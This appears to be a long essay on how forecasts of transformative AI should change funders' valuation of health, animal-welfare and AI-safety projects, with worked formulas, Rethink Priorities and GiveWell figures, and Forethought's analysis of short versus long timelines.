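Podgorski argues, however, that factual beliefs can depend on moral ones, and that existing theories of moral uncertainty have unacceptable implications when they do. One of these theories holds that only uncertainty about facts matters to what we ought to do. *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant if Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?* (2021) replies that people who hold this view can avoid the problem. A funder who divides money between moral views already thinks that moral uncertainty matters, so it doesn't need to settle that dispute. But it should check whether its TAI forecast depends on moral beliefs.

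A forecast can depend on morality if its milestone is defined in moral terms. For example, the date of the first AI whose welfare matters depends on which beings have moral status, so people with different moral theories could give different dates even if they agreed on the facts about every machine ever built. TAI is defined by the size of its effect on the world, so its date doesn't depend on morality in this way.

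A timeline could also depend on worldview through trust. If longtermists turned out to be right about ethics, a funder might reasonably trust their judgement about AI a little more. If it raised the weight on the 60% forecast from 50% to 55%, its credence in TAI by 2032 would rise from 35% to 37.5%. That dependence is real, but far too small to justify using a forecast of 60% for one moral view and 10% for another.

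### Different standards of evidence

The best case for worldview-specific timelines is that many worldviews include standards of evidence as well as moral claims. Cotra describes such a difference between teams at Open Philanthropy. She says the people working on near-term causes didn't deny that the future matters, and that they funded Target Malaria, an ambitious attempt to eradicate the disease, partly because it would spare people not yet born. She compared them to economists and the longtermist team to philosophers. The near-term team trusted measurement and quantitative comparison, and was wary of philosophical arguments for abandoning every other goal. If the two teams read the same material about AI, they could easily reach different forecasts without either being careless.

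*Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (Häberli, 2025) discusses how other causes should respond to AI. One commenter on the essay outlined a possible sceptical reading. Like Cotra in 2021, the commenter gave weight to base rates and to markets, which were not pricing in TAI soon. The commenter also suggested that a community that finds the end of the world exciting might talk itself into believing that it is near, especially if sceptics stand to lose status or funding. Häberli answered that these points were mostly about base rates and social dynamics, while many people now based their views on observable trends in AI capabilities and investment. The commenter still found it speculative to infer a rapid and complete transformation from those trends.

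They disagreed about how reliable a method is, and neither of them appealed to a moral view. Let R be the claim that extrapolating recent trends is a reliable guide to AI progress over the next several years. Suppose the funder's credence in TAI by 2032 is 60% if R is true and 10% if R is false, and its credence in R is 50%. Its overall credence in TAI by 2032 is then 35%. A worldview that includes R should have a shorter timeline than one that rejects it, so the argument from standards of evidence succeeds.

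However, it attaches the timeline to R, and people with any moral view can accept or reject R. An animal advocate may trust trend extrapolation, and a longtermist may think it worthless. If the funder's moral views are independent of R, the funder should use 35% for all of them when deciding what to fund.

The funder should also revise its credence in R as evidence comes in. Suppose it sees news that is three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2032 as if it doesn't, and has no other bearing on R. Its credence in T should then rise from 35% to about 62%, and its credence in R from 50% to about 65%, since a forecasting method reasonably earns more trust when its predictions start to look right. The same news gives no reason to change the credence in any moral view.

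Even if a health team makes no prediction about TAI and won't act on such weak evidence, it still has to choose between the projects. The slow one is better only if the probability of TAI by 2032 is below 50%, so a risk-neutral team that funds it is acting as if the probability were that low. A preference for measurable results might even favour the fast project, since the team would see sooner whether it had worked.

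### Representing a worldview as its holders hold it

Suppose a funder replaces the beliefs about the future in the global health worldview with an average that includes the AI team's forecast. People who hold that worldview could object that the funder is presenting a new worldview as theirs.

Rethink Priorities faced some of this pressure when it modelled work on global catastrophic risks. Its model largely assumes a "time of perils", in which humanity faces unusually high risk now but much lower risk later if it survives. One of the researchers said this assumption made the calculation tractable, and that the team also wanted to represent the field in a way its members would consider fair.

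The assumption is central to what those members recommend. Cotra said in the same interview that Open Philanthropy was not convinced that reducing existential risk would be the top priority if humanity continued on Earth much as now, even for many more generations. Without a later, safer period, preventing one catastrophe today might only leave time for another to happen, so the benefit would fade over time. Without that factual belief, longtermism could therefore lose its best-known recommendation, which is to reduce existential risk.

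The argument concerns what the holders of W believe, but P(T given W) is what the funder should believe about T if W is correct. These can be quite different, because people can be right about what matters and wrong about when TAI will arrive. Suppose a trustee manages money for a woman who wants to leave as much as possible to her grandchildren and is sure that a certain company will never fail. If the trustee has good reason to expect the company to collapse, he serves her aims by selling her shares in it. Likewise, a funder acting for people who want children to survive malaria and flourish should use its best forecast of the world those children will live in.

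The same goes for the time of perils assumption. If the case for reducing existential risk weakens when the funder uses its own credence in that assumption, the case depended on a fact the funder is unsure about. The Rethink Priorities researcher called including other possible paths for future risk a real area for improvement.

Faithful representation matters more when an adviser answers to an actual donor. An adviser who thinks the donor's timeline is wrong can try to change her mind, but shouldn't replace her timeline without telling her. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* leaves room for the donor's own view by letting users of its model set their own multiplier for the effect of AI on each fund. A donor who is torn between two moral views still has only one overall credence that TAI will arrive by 2032, and she should use it under both.

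The holders' own beliefs are also the right input for a separate comparison of what each team would fund if left to itself. A board may want to see this comparison before it decides anything.

### Distrust of long arguments

Some funders doubt their own reasoning more than any particular forecast. Cotra compared following the longtermist argument to riding "a train going to crazy town". The near-term team gets off before the stop where reducing existential risk is the only thing that matters. Cotra had once been more willing to stay on, but further along she met the "simulation argument", which suggests that our world may be a computer simulation run by some future civilisation, and other arguments whose conclusions she found uncomfortably strange. She then had more sympathy for people who had got off one stop earlier.

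Karnofsky leaned towards "cluster thinking" because he doubted enormous expected-value ratios. Cluster thinking draws on several separate perspectives and limits each one's influence on the decision. A funder might apply this to timelines by letting its health team ignore TAI forecasts, so that badly wrong forecasts would not affect the whole budget.

This argument has a gap when applied to timelines, because the stops on Cotra's line are mostly philosophical claims. One is that a larger future population is better, and another is that the chance of settling space therefore outweighs nearly everything else. Someone who rejects either claim has a reason to put less credence in longtermism, but no new evidence about when TAI will arrive.

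A funder can also distrust its forecasts. Let W now be the claim that its arguments about AI are worthless, and suppose it would then fall back on a forecast of 10%. P(T given W) is then 10%, which is lower than P(T). But the arguments would be worthless for both the AI team and the health team, so this possibility should lower both teams' forecasts equally. The funder in the example already made this sort of adjustment when it went from 60% to 35% by giving equal weight to a much lower forecast.

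The funder may also distrust the averaging and say only that the probability is between 10% and 60%. P(T given W) can't express this position because it is a single probability. The funder could still choose sensibly by finding the split of money that minimises its largest possible shortfall from the best choice across that range. That split puts 80% in the slow project and 20% in the fast one, and falls at most 16 units short. The even split that the two teams arrived at falls 40 units short if the true probability is 10%. So even this cautious funder does better by applying one range of forecasts to the whole budget.

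Separate teams can still improve the forecast. A health team that has not absorbed the AI team's assumptions may notice a mistake that ten people who share them would miss. The funder can ask each team for its own estimate before the teams discuss the question, then combine the estimates before spending the money.

### The complaint about tacit assumptions

In practice, many teams have no explicit timeline to share. In *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?*, freedomandutility (2022) asked whether effective altruists in other fields mostly ignored AI forecasts when, for example, they chose between donating now and later or estimated the risk from climate change past 2043. Häberli complained more directly that the community had divided into people who work on AI safety because they expect TAI and people who work on other causes, "implicitly acting as if transformative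 AI is not coming". He wanted people working on every cause to consider whether their projects would still make sense if AI reshaped the world over the next 10 to 15 years, but he was not asking everyone to move to AI safety.

One commenter in the 2022 discussion offered a defence, based on a "very rough" understanding that Open Philanthropy's global health team potentially differed from its longtermist team in both values and epistemic approach, relying more on common-sense ways of doing good. Cotra's account of the two teams broadly supports this.

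The defence works for a team that has considered the evidence about TAI and found it weak, because that team has a forecast the funder should take into account. It fails when a team has never considered the question and uses a spreadsheet that extends present trends in wages and disease rates to 2060. That team may assess evidence about bednets well, but it hasn't applied the same approach to AI. The two teams look the same from the outside, so the funder has to ask whether they have considered the evidence about TAI.

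People also choose causes for personal fit and opportunity, as Häberli acknowledged, so no one can infer their timelines from the causes they work on. One student who replied to him put the probability of AI that can do AI research on its own at 25% by 2040 and 50% by 2060. He planned to stay on his current path because he saw little he could contribute to AI safety within a few years.

Some projects also don't depend much on when TAI arrives. Another commenter on the essay argued that the Shrimp Welfare Project would still be extremely cost-effective if the world were certain to end in ten years. In the 2022 discussion, someone who worked for the Against Malaria Foundation said that timelines made no difference to the day-to-day work of distributing bednets more efficiently. The charity did follow other technologies that could soon affect its work, including vaccines, gene drives and new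 insecticides. These projects are closer to the fast project in the example, which is worth 100 on either team's forecast, so their staff aren't necessarily assuming anything about TAI.

The way a model records benefits can make them seem to arrive sooner than they do. In a worked example from Rethink Priorities, about 90% of the lives-saved effect for GiveWell falls within the first five years. If the model credits a child's whole remaining life to the year in which a bednet prevents her death, much of that benefit comes in later decades, which TAI might change. The date of TAI could then matter, even though the 90% figure suggests it hardly does.

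A funder can check whether a team relies on a tacit timeline assumption by recalculating the value of the team's projects with a 10% chance of TAI by 2032 and then with 60%. If the ranking changes, the team should say which probability it is using and why; otherwise, it does not need to settle its timeline. The team may have good reasons for a low number, such as doubts about extrapolation or about how quickly clinics adopt new technology. The AI team also has to answer those doubts, because if they are sound, its own forecast is too high.

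## How a timeline changes the value of health, animal and other non-AI projects

To recalculate a project's value under two timelines, a funder needs to know when its benefits arrive and how much of each benefit would remain if TAI came first. A single cost-effectiveness figure leaves out both. For example, a bednet that prevents a death next year and a reform that gives a country better nurses in 2045 can look equally good in a table of life-years per dollar.

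### Dating the benefits

The funder starts by splitting the project's benefits into periods. For each period *t*, let *b(t)* be the benefit expected then if AI changes nothing important, *S(t)* the probability that TAI has not arrived by then, and *m* the share of the benefit that survives its arrival. The project's value is the sum over all periods:

V = Σ b(t) × [S(t) + (1 − S(t)) × m].

If *m* is 0, TAI eliminates every benefit the project would have produced after TAI arrives. If *m* is 1, TAI makes no difference to the project and the funder can ignore the timeline. *m* can also exceed 1, in which case TAI increases the later benefits.

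The lives-saved effect for GiveWell, from the walkthrough of Rethink Priorities' model, is a real profile to apply this to. The table compares it with an invented slow project that has the same total, which could be the nursing reform, and includes two invented timelines.

| | 0–5 years | 5–10 years | 10–20 years | 20–100 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, b(t) | 11,706 | 910 | 325 | 65 | 13,006 |
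| Slow project, b(t) | 0 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 5,006 | 13,006 |
| Short timeline, S(t) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | |
| Long timeline, S(t) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.4 | |

The long timeline is close to the forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. After the conversion described earlier, that forecast gives about an 80% chance of no AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance of none by 2065. The short timeline fits the view that TAI will probably arrive within ten years.

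Take the harshest case, *m* = 0. Under the short timeline the GiveWell line is worth

11,706 × 0.8 + 910 × 0.4 + 325 × 0.2 + 65 × 0.05 ≈ 9,797.

The GiveWell project is worth 12,595 under the long timeline and about 22% less under the short one. The slow project is worth 8,642 under the long timeline and 2,250 under the short one, a drop of about 74%. Without AI, the two projects are worth the same. GiveWell is worth 46% more than the slow project under the long timeline, and more than four times as much under the short one.

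Dividing each value by 13,006 gives the project's AI multiplier. Depending on the timeline, the multiplier is 0.97 or 0.75 for GiveWell and 0.66 or 0.17 for the slow project. A flat discount, such as the 40% that Rethink Priorities first applied to all non-AI funds, can't reflect these differences.

The periods are coarse, especially the last one, which gives benefits in year 21 and year 99 the same *S(t)* even though TAI is much less likely to have arrived by year 21. The lives-saved line also covers only about two-thirds of GiveWell's score in the walkthrough. The rest comes from less disability and higher incomes. If some of that income is what healthier children earn as adults, the fund's benefits arrive later on average than this line suggests.

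### When a saved life counts

The result for GiveWell depends on whether its line counts a saved life in full when the child is saved or year by year as the child lives. Rethink Priorities doesn't state this in the walkthrough, but the numbers make it almost certain.

The walkthrough calls the effect "lives saved" but then multiplies it by the moral weight for human life-years. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* also lists the effect as human life-years, and gives impact per $1 million. At 13,006 life-years per $1 million, each life-year costs about $77, close to the $100 GiveWell was estimating when Karnofsky wrote about worldviews. If the figures were whole lives, each life would cost $77, which is far too low.

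GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* explains that its model of seasonal malaria medicine treats children the medicine saves as "returned to average life expectancy". If that means 60 more years, a child saved tomorrow would live only five of them, about 8%, in the first five years. The line has 90% of its life-years in that period, so it almost certainly counts all of a child's remaining years at the date the child is saved.

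That is the right date for judging whether AI will make bednets unnecessary. If TAI ends malaria in 2035, nets will save nobody in 2040, but children whom nets saved in 2028 will still have been saved. Nets last only about three years, so a donor who pays for them now gets nearly all their protection before most forecasters expect a world without malaria, and can check the forecasts again before buying more.

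Extinction is different, because it would also take away the later years of children who have already been saved. A girl saved by a net in 2028 who dies with everyone else in 2035 gains seven years instead of 60. To allow for this, the modeller has to count each life-year in the period when it is lived. If all the children in the GiveWell line are saved two and a half years from now and live for another 60, the same 13,006 life-years are split across the four periods as roughly 542, 1,084, 2,168 and 9,213. If TAI were certain to cause extinction on arrival, they would be worth 6,947 under the long timeline and 1,761 under the short one, a fall of 75%, which would make the bednets as sensitive to the timeline as the nursing reform.

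A modeller therefore needs both dates, and should keep extinction separate from AI's other effects. In Rethink Priorities' model, for example, the AI multiplier excludes the chance that extinction cuts a fund's impact short, which the model includes elsewhere.

### Estimating what survives

Dating the benefits is mostly bookkeeping. Choosing *m* is much harder, because it is an average over very different things that TAI might do. Consider a campaign for cage-free rules that would protect hens for decades, with these invented probabilities for the world after TAI:

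- a 40% chance that AI ends poultry farming, which leaves the rules worth nothing;
- a 10% chance that everyone dies, with the same result;
- a 30% chance that farming goes on much as before, so the rules keep their full value;
- a 20% chance that farming expands and the rules protect twice as many hens.

The average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. Someone who assigns higher probabilities to the first two outcomes will get a lower average, and can be asked to defend those probabilities.

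How much the timeline matters depends on this choice. The next table shows how each project's value changes when the funder moves from the long timeline to the short one. In the GiveWell row, the value is dated to the time of the rescue.

| m | GiveWell | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −22% | −74% |
| 0.5 | −11% | −30% |
| 1 | none | none |
| 1.5 | +11% | +21% |

At *m* = 1.5, an earlier TAI raises the value of both projects, and it raises the slow one's more. A funder can't even tell from a date alone whether it raises or lowers a project's value.

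People in effective altruism now often say that AI makes work on other causes nearly useless, which amounts to setting *m* close to 0 for all of them. Some reach that conclusion because they expect TAI to go well, and others because they expect it to go badly.

### If AI solves the problem

Even if a superintelligent AI that shares human aims eventually eradicates malaria and ends factory farming, as optimists expect, today's bednets and cage-free campaigns would not be wasted, because help is needed in the meantime. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* points out, about charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation, that a transformation in ten years does nothing for those who are suffering now. The formula already allows for this by counting benefits before TAI in full, which is why the GiveWell line keeps three-quarters of its value under the short timeline even when *m*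 is 0.

For later benefits, the optimist needs to explain how AI would solve the problem. Intelligence helps most with invention, but a treatment that works in the laboratory still has to pass trials, go into production and reach patients, and someone has to pay for each stage. Effective HIV drugs have existed for decades, but recent political decisions in the United States removed much of the money and infrastructure for delivering them, which a better drug would not have prevented.

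Problems that need several kinds of progress are harder for AI to solve alone. Suppose ending factory farming requires a cheap meat substitute, laws that allow its sale, and consumers who will eat it, and that the chances of getting these within ten years of TAI are 90%, 50% and 50% respectively. If these chances are independent, the chance of getting all three is 22.5%. The combined chance is probably higher, because a very cheap substitute would weaken both legal and cultural resistance, but it can't exceed 50%, which is well short of the near certainty that the optimist needs.

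The value of *m* should also depend on industry opposition. AI can help researchers develop malaria drugs, and no industry has a stake in malaria continuing. Meat companies have a lot of money at stake and will use AI to cut costs and to lobby. An AI that does what most people now want might well make factory farming cheaper and larger, because most people buy its products. On these grounds, *m* should be lower for bednets than for cage-free campaigns. But a low *m* reduces the value of bednets only slightly, because so many of the lives they save are saved early.

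People disagree about how fast meat grown from cells could replace farmed meat. Sceptics think companies would need years to build the factories and bring the price down. However, AI might design an efficient process without years of trial and error. Investors made rich by AI would then have a proven design and could fund many plants at once, so the change might take a couple of years. This seems a good answer to the point about factories, and at least some defenders of present-day animal work accept it. But they doubt that people would eat the product, because consumers have taken to substitutes slowly so far, and they worry that legal barriers would deter investors from funding the plants. Habits might change quickly if the price fell far enough, but nobody has much basis for predicting this.

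One commenter on Häberli's essay quoted a more extreme view, that no agricultural industry would survive TAI in any meaningful sense. Some people might still want meat from real animals, but hardly anyone would want those animals to suffer, and preventing their suffering would cost next to nothing. The exception is that if TAI could lock in values that people would reject on reflection, and those values led to enormous animal suffering, preventing that should come before nearly everything else in animal welfare. On this view, *m* varies even within animal welfare, from about 0 for better cages to far above 1 for work on the values that AI systems and their owners will act on.

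TAI could exist for years before it changes anything in a rural clinic or a poultry shed, so *S(t)* should be the probability that AI has not yet transformed the project's own field, rather than the probability that TAI has not arrived. If that transformation takes five years after TAI arrives, the short timeline's probabilities become roughly 1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05, and the slow project's value at *m* = 0 rises from 2,250 to about 3,650. Someone can therefore expect TAI very soon and still give a good deal of weight to health projects that pay off in the late 2030s.

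### If AI causes a catastrophe

Pessimists argue that if AI kills everyone, it won't matter how many children had bednets. A nuclear war could also make most charity pointless, but few people conclude that every charity should drop its work to try to prevent one.

AI differs from nuclear war mainly in how likely people think a catastrophe is. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from AI, figures he has since revised slightly. A risk a hundred times as large is a strong reason to work on AI, but it lowers the value of other work much less, because Ord's estimate still leaves a 9 in 10 chance that the AI catastrophe doesn't happen.

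If TAI has a 10% chance of causing extinction when it arrives and otherwise leaves the children's lives as they were, then *m* is 0.9. With its life-years dated by when people live them, the GiveWell line is then worth 12,400 under the long timeline and 11,882 under the short one, a fall of 4%. The fall is 26% if the chance of extinction is 50%, and it reaches the full 75% only if extinction is certain. Some researchers believe that extinction is by far the most likely result of building superhuman AI with methods similar to today's. For them the argument holds for both health and animal work.

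To combine the optimist's and the pessimist's arguments, suppose that TAI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise ends malaria on the day it arrives. Under the short timeline, rescues worth 9,797 life-years come before TAI. The risk of extinction reduces their expected value by at most a tenth, leaving at least 8,817 life-years, or 68% of the original value. These are about the worst assumptions for bednets short of a high probability of extinction.

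Everyone stays alive in some bad outcomes, such as a permanent dictatorship or factory farming on a far larger scale than today. The possibility of TAI makes work that would make such outcomes less likely or less terrible more valuable.

### If AI makes today's plans obsolete

Other people make no firm prediction about whether TAI will go well, but expect it to change prices, laws, governments and values so much that present plans will no longer make sense. They conclude that charities should build up their resources and wait. A donor could save the money in the meantime, and giving later has its own advantages and drawbacks.

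Uncertainty lowers *m* only if surprises do more harm than good on average. If TAI is equally likely to double a project's later benefits or destroy them, *m* averages 1, and the present plan is still worth its original estimate. A detailed plan for the 2040s should probably have an *m* well below 1, because surprises would probably do it more harm than good. For example, a programme to build village clinics depends on today's diseases, wages and roads, and many changes could make the clinics useless while few would make them twice as useful.

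An organisation that can change its projects is in a better position. When a donor asked Rethink Priorities why so much of its fund went to animal welfare given AI progress, Marcus Davis replied that the animal funds don't have to carry on with the same projects forever. For example, AI might make it vastly cheaper to monitor conditions on farms, and the funds could move money towards that. The donor suspected that organisations change less easily than Davis implied, and that staff who work on pandemics could move to other work more easily than animal advocates could. Both points seem right, and they imply a higher *m* for a fund with a record of changing its projects than for a grant tied to one programme.

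Some research also keeps its value. People will probably still want to know whether chickens are sentient and what makes them suffer, unless someone engineers chickens that don't suffer. And if animal charities closed until the effects of AI were clearer, they would lose their experienced staff just when companies and governments were deciding how to use AI on farms.

Confident predictions of upheaval have failed before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring something quite unforeseeable, the century would end in one of three ways: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a collapse in population, or a single world government with a monopoly on major weapons. None of them happened, and conventional armies and diplomacy continued to matter throughout the nuclear age. One failed prediction is weak evidence about AI, which may have far wider uses than a bomb, but it is a reason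 to keep some probability on a future in which current non-AI projects still matter.

The argument for waiting also applies to much current work on AI, though its supporters usually don't intend it to. If nobody can plan for the world after TAI, that work will go wrong too, because it was designed for today's systems, companies and laws.

### Projects that gain value

Some projects become more valuable if TAI arrives. One example is controls on the sale of ingredients for biological weapons. At present few people know how to make such a weapon, so the controls stop few attacks. Suppose that only one group that wants to carry out an attack has the knowledge, and that the controls stop half of all attempts. They prevent half an attack in expectation. If AI raises the number of such groups to 20, the same controls prevent ten attacks, and *m* is 20. If AI also helps those groups find substitutes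 for the controlled ingredients, so that the controls stop only one attempt in ten, they prevent two attacks and *m* is 4. These invented numbers illustrate how removing one barrier to an attack raises the value of the barriers that remain.

Rethink Priorities originally also applied its discount for AI to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons. Davis thought a later version might treat them differently, partly because some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe involve biology. Better access to protective equipment would help against an engineered pandemic whether or not AI helped design it, so he considered such work perhaps more robust to uncertainty about AI than some projects in other causes.

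The same reasoning can apply to animals. If advocates could predict which technology would let AI make factory farming more intensive, a campaign to ban that technology early would be worth more in a world with TAI than in one without it. Efforts to include animals' interests in the values of AI systems would also be worth more, if those values are likely to last.

The effect on education projects is less clear. Häberli cited two studies of AI tutoring. In Nigeria in 2024, 15- and 16-year-olds used a chatbot to study English twice a week for six weeks and reportedly made two years' normal progress. In Ghana, students who used a maths tutor on WhatsApp for eight months improved by 5.13 points on a 35-question test, compared with 2.12 for the control group, although a quarter of the participants dropped out. If such results are reliable, they raise *b(t)* for a charity that distributes AI tutors,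 because the gains come from systems that already exist. They might also lower the value of a charity that prints textbooks. A commenter objected that a chatbot in a classroom is very different from the general AI that safety researchers worry about. Häberli agreed that people shouldn't base their view of the future too closely on current models, but thought it could be important to plan for AI teachers that soon outperform every human teacher.

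Probably few existing projects have an *m* above 1. Funders picked them as the best options for a world without TAI, so they will usually suit a world with TAI less well. A claim that AI makes a project more valuable needs a specific mechanism to support it, as in the weapon ingredients case.

### Undercutting and outweighing

Many people who favour AI work would accept nearly all of this without changing their minds. They can grant that bednets will do as much good as ever and still believe that AI work does far more. AI undercuts a project when it lowers the project's own value, and outweighs it when work on AI is worth more, whether or not the project has lost value.

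Undercutting changes the ranking only when the AI project's value lies between the other project's values with and without the loss. Suppose that an AI project with the same budget is worth 20,000 life-years under either timeline. It beats both the GiveWell line and the slow project, which would each be worth 13,006 if AI changed nothing, so the value of *m* doesn't affect the decision. Now suppose that the AI project is worth 5,000. At *m* = 0, the slow project is worth more than the AI project under the long timeline (8,642) and less under the short one (2,250). The GiveWell line beats the AI project under both timelines.

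Defenders of the other causes doubt that AI work always outweighs the rest. Some very large projects on factory farming or climate change might compete with it, especially where AI won't help much, and others, such as controls on weapon ingredients, become more valuable because of AI. They add that proving bednets useless wouldn't show that any AI project works. Some AI safety efforts may have brought the danger closer, since people worried about AI risk have founded and funded some of the companies that build these systems. AI work therefore needs a case of its own, but these replies don't refute the claim that it outweighs most other work. A funder can settle that only by estimating the value of the AI projects too.

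Asking whether a project survives TAI is also risky, because a charity will usually find some reason to carry on, perhaps after small changes. Asking what would do the most good if TAI came soon might lead it to an entirely different list of projects.

A more moderate version of the undercutting argument holds that TAI removes 50–90% of the value of other causes rather than all of it. If work on factory farming kept only 30% of its value, a funder who had thought it twice as good as an AI project would find it 60% as good, and should move the money. Defenders of the other causes agree that AI can remove a large part of many projects' expected value. But they object to applying even this milder discount to every cause, because AI could also worsen some problems or raise the stakes of present decisions.

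The two projects in the table support that objection. Even at *m* = 0 and under the short timeline, the bednets in the GiveWell line lose only 25% of their value if the modeller counts each life's full value at the date it is saved, while the slow project loses 83%. A general discount of 50–90% is therefore about right for the slow project but much too severe for the bednets. Some rankings would also stay the same under a severe discount. If TAI removed 90% of the value of the hen campaigns and none of the malaria charity's, Karnofsky's donor who counts a person's year as 100 hen-years would still prefer the campaigns, by a factor of 10 instead of 100.

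## How timelines affect AI work and the timing of giving

The date of TAI also changes how much AI projects can achieve. If TAI comes in two years, a safety researcher has little time and few colleagues. If it comes in twenty, she has more of both, but other people may solve the problem without her. Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if a given timeline is correct.

A scenario's weight in a decision is proportional to its probability times its leverage, which is how much good each dollar does in that scenario. Suppose a funder thinks TAI has a 30% chance of arriving early and a 70% chance of arriving late, and that its money does three times as much good if TAI arrives early. The products are 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for the early scenario and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for the late one, so the early scenario gets 0.9 ÷ 1.6 = 56% of the weight. If leverage were the same in both, it would get 30%.

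People with different worldviews can arrive at these different weights from the same beliefs. Suppose two people agree that a policy team could cut the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, by 0.3 percentage points if TAI comes early and by 0.1 points if it comes late. They also agree that the team would improve the lives of farm animals equally in either case. If the first person cares mostly about human survival, they will see three times the leverage in the early scenario, while if the second cares mostly about animals, they will see no difference. The first then has reason to plan mainly for early TAI and the second mainly for late TAI.

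People with these worldviews would still accept the same bets on when TAI will arrive. If those with the first worldview really believed early TAI had a 56% chance, they would use that figure for every project, but leverage varies between projects. They might give the early scenario almost no weight when assessing a university course whose students need ten years to become useful.

A modeller who confuses a scenario's probability with its weight in planning will count leverage twice. If she hears that a team plans mainly for early TAI, enters 56% as the probability of early TAI, and then multiplies by the leverage of three, the early scenario gets 79% of the weight.

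### The argument from neglectedness

Many people who work on AI risk give short timelines extra weight because fewer people will have worked on the problem if TAI arrives soon. Suppose people do 10,000 person-years of safety work before TAI if it comes early and 30,000 if it comes late, and each doubling of that work does the same amount of good. One more person-year then achieves three times as much in the early scenario. The danger is probably also greater in that scenario, so there is more risk to remove.

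*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, accepts both points but argues that they leave out a lot. Longer timelines give people more time to work out what would help and to build up money, staff and knowledge. Forethought puts the effective altruism community's past growth at 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply the community's resources by between two and six.

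However, the same growth makes the late scenario less neglected. Someone who does one year of work and then stops contributes one part in 10,000 in the early scenario and one in 30,000 in the late one. If she instead spends the year training others, who go on to train more, her contribution may triple along with the field. Her share would then be the same in both scenarios, and the neglectedness argument would give her no reason to favour the early one. The argument works best for effort that doesn't compound, such as an experienced researcher's next experiment.

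### Forethought's three scenarios

Forethought compares three dates for fully automated AI research and development. It expects AI to improve rapidly after that, in an "intelligence explosion".

- **By the end of 2027 (short):** one of today's leading American companies very probably gets there first, mostly through better software, and AI then improves very fast. Governments and most industries have barely adopted AI. Safety funders are rich but can't spend most of their money usefully in time.
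- **By the end of 2035 (medium):** the United States probably still leads, though China has a substantial chance. AI at today's level or better has had about a decade to spread through the economy, and the intelligence explosion is probably slower.
- **By the end of 2045 (long):** the United States and China are about equally likely to lead. The explosion is probably slower again, which might give funders time to hire large amounts of human-level AI labour while people still control it.

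Some projects suit only short timelines or only long ones. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable on short timelines. Outreach to school pupils, support for politicians in junior offices and building a strong AI safety field in China all need longer timelines. Forethought adds that people can't always put off these projects without some loss, so a funder may need to start them now even if it thinks short timelines are quite likely.

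To compare leverage, Forethought sets aside how likely each scenario is and treats the expected value of the future as a product:

probability of avoiding AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover.

Work against takeover raises the chance that no takeover happens, so its benefit is the reduction in risk times the value of the future it protects. Forethought calls this takeover impact. Trajectory impact comes from raising the value of the future if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Its benefit is the improvement times the chance that no takeover happens. The neglectedness argument concerns only the reduction in risk, so it leaves out any difference in the value of the future being protected.

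That value could rise or fall with longer timelines. A slower explosion gives institutions more warning, and the world would have eight to eighteen more years of science and philosophy to draw on. But longer timelines give authoritarian governments, especially China's, more influence over the outcome. They also prolong the period in which AI might help someone make a bioweapon, or rivalry over AI might start a war between great powers.

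Two people, whom the note calls Mia and Will, estimated the chance of getting past each of four obstacles to a "near-best" future. They assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in reaching such a future. Each probability in the table assumes that AI has not taken over and that the world has got past the obstacles in the rows above.

| Probability of | Mia: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Will: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
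|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controlling nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No major failure of moral reflection or of bargaining between values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
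| Product, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, which makes the future in her medium scenario about 1.75 times as valuable as in her long one, not 1.93 times as published. With this correction, Mia and Will both still estimate that the future is most valuable on medium timelines, about 1.3 times (Mia) or 1.5 times (Will) as valuable as on short ones. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could cut it there by more than about 1.3 points (using Mia's estimates) or 1.5 points (using Will's).

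Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field can do so. It doubts that funders can, because new organisations take time to absorb money. Suppose a researcher and a funder both think the short and medium scenarios equally likely and both accept Mia's figures. If the researcher can cut risk by two points in the short scenario and one in the medium, she should give the short scenario 61% of the weight. If the funder can cut risk by half a point in the short scenario and one in the medium, it should give the short scenario 28%. These weights differ even though the researcher and funder share the same beliefs and values, so a modeller has to calculate leverage for each kind of project, not once for a whole worldview.

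Forethought thinks that work against takeover has the most leverage if full automation is two to ten years away, nearer two for direct work and nearer ten for funding. For work on the future's course, it tentatively favours timelines of more than ten years, mostly because takeover seems less likely then. By that point more people will have worked on safety, and a slower explosion would let developers use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. On the other hand, today's systems learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to align with human values, while a later design might not be. Forethought also can't tell whether people could improve the future's course more on long timelines, because they would understand the problem better but might have lost their present influence over the leading AI companies.

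The numbers are weak, as Forethought admits. It calls the note rough and says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily put short timelines highest. Will was particularly unsure about the last of the four probabilities. If it were the same in every scenario, his ratio of medium to short timelines would fall from about 1.5 to 1.3. The case for including the value of the future at all is much stronger than the case for any of these figures.

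The figures also contain moral judgements. Deciding whose values are "good enough" requires a view about what is good, and Will gives some weight to a narrow standard that only people sympathetic to utilitarianism would meet. Someone who shares Mia and Will's forecast but cares only about whether people alive now survive might value all three futures about equally. The ratio would then be about 1, and they should favour the short scenario whenever their work reduces risk more there.

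### Giving now or later

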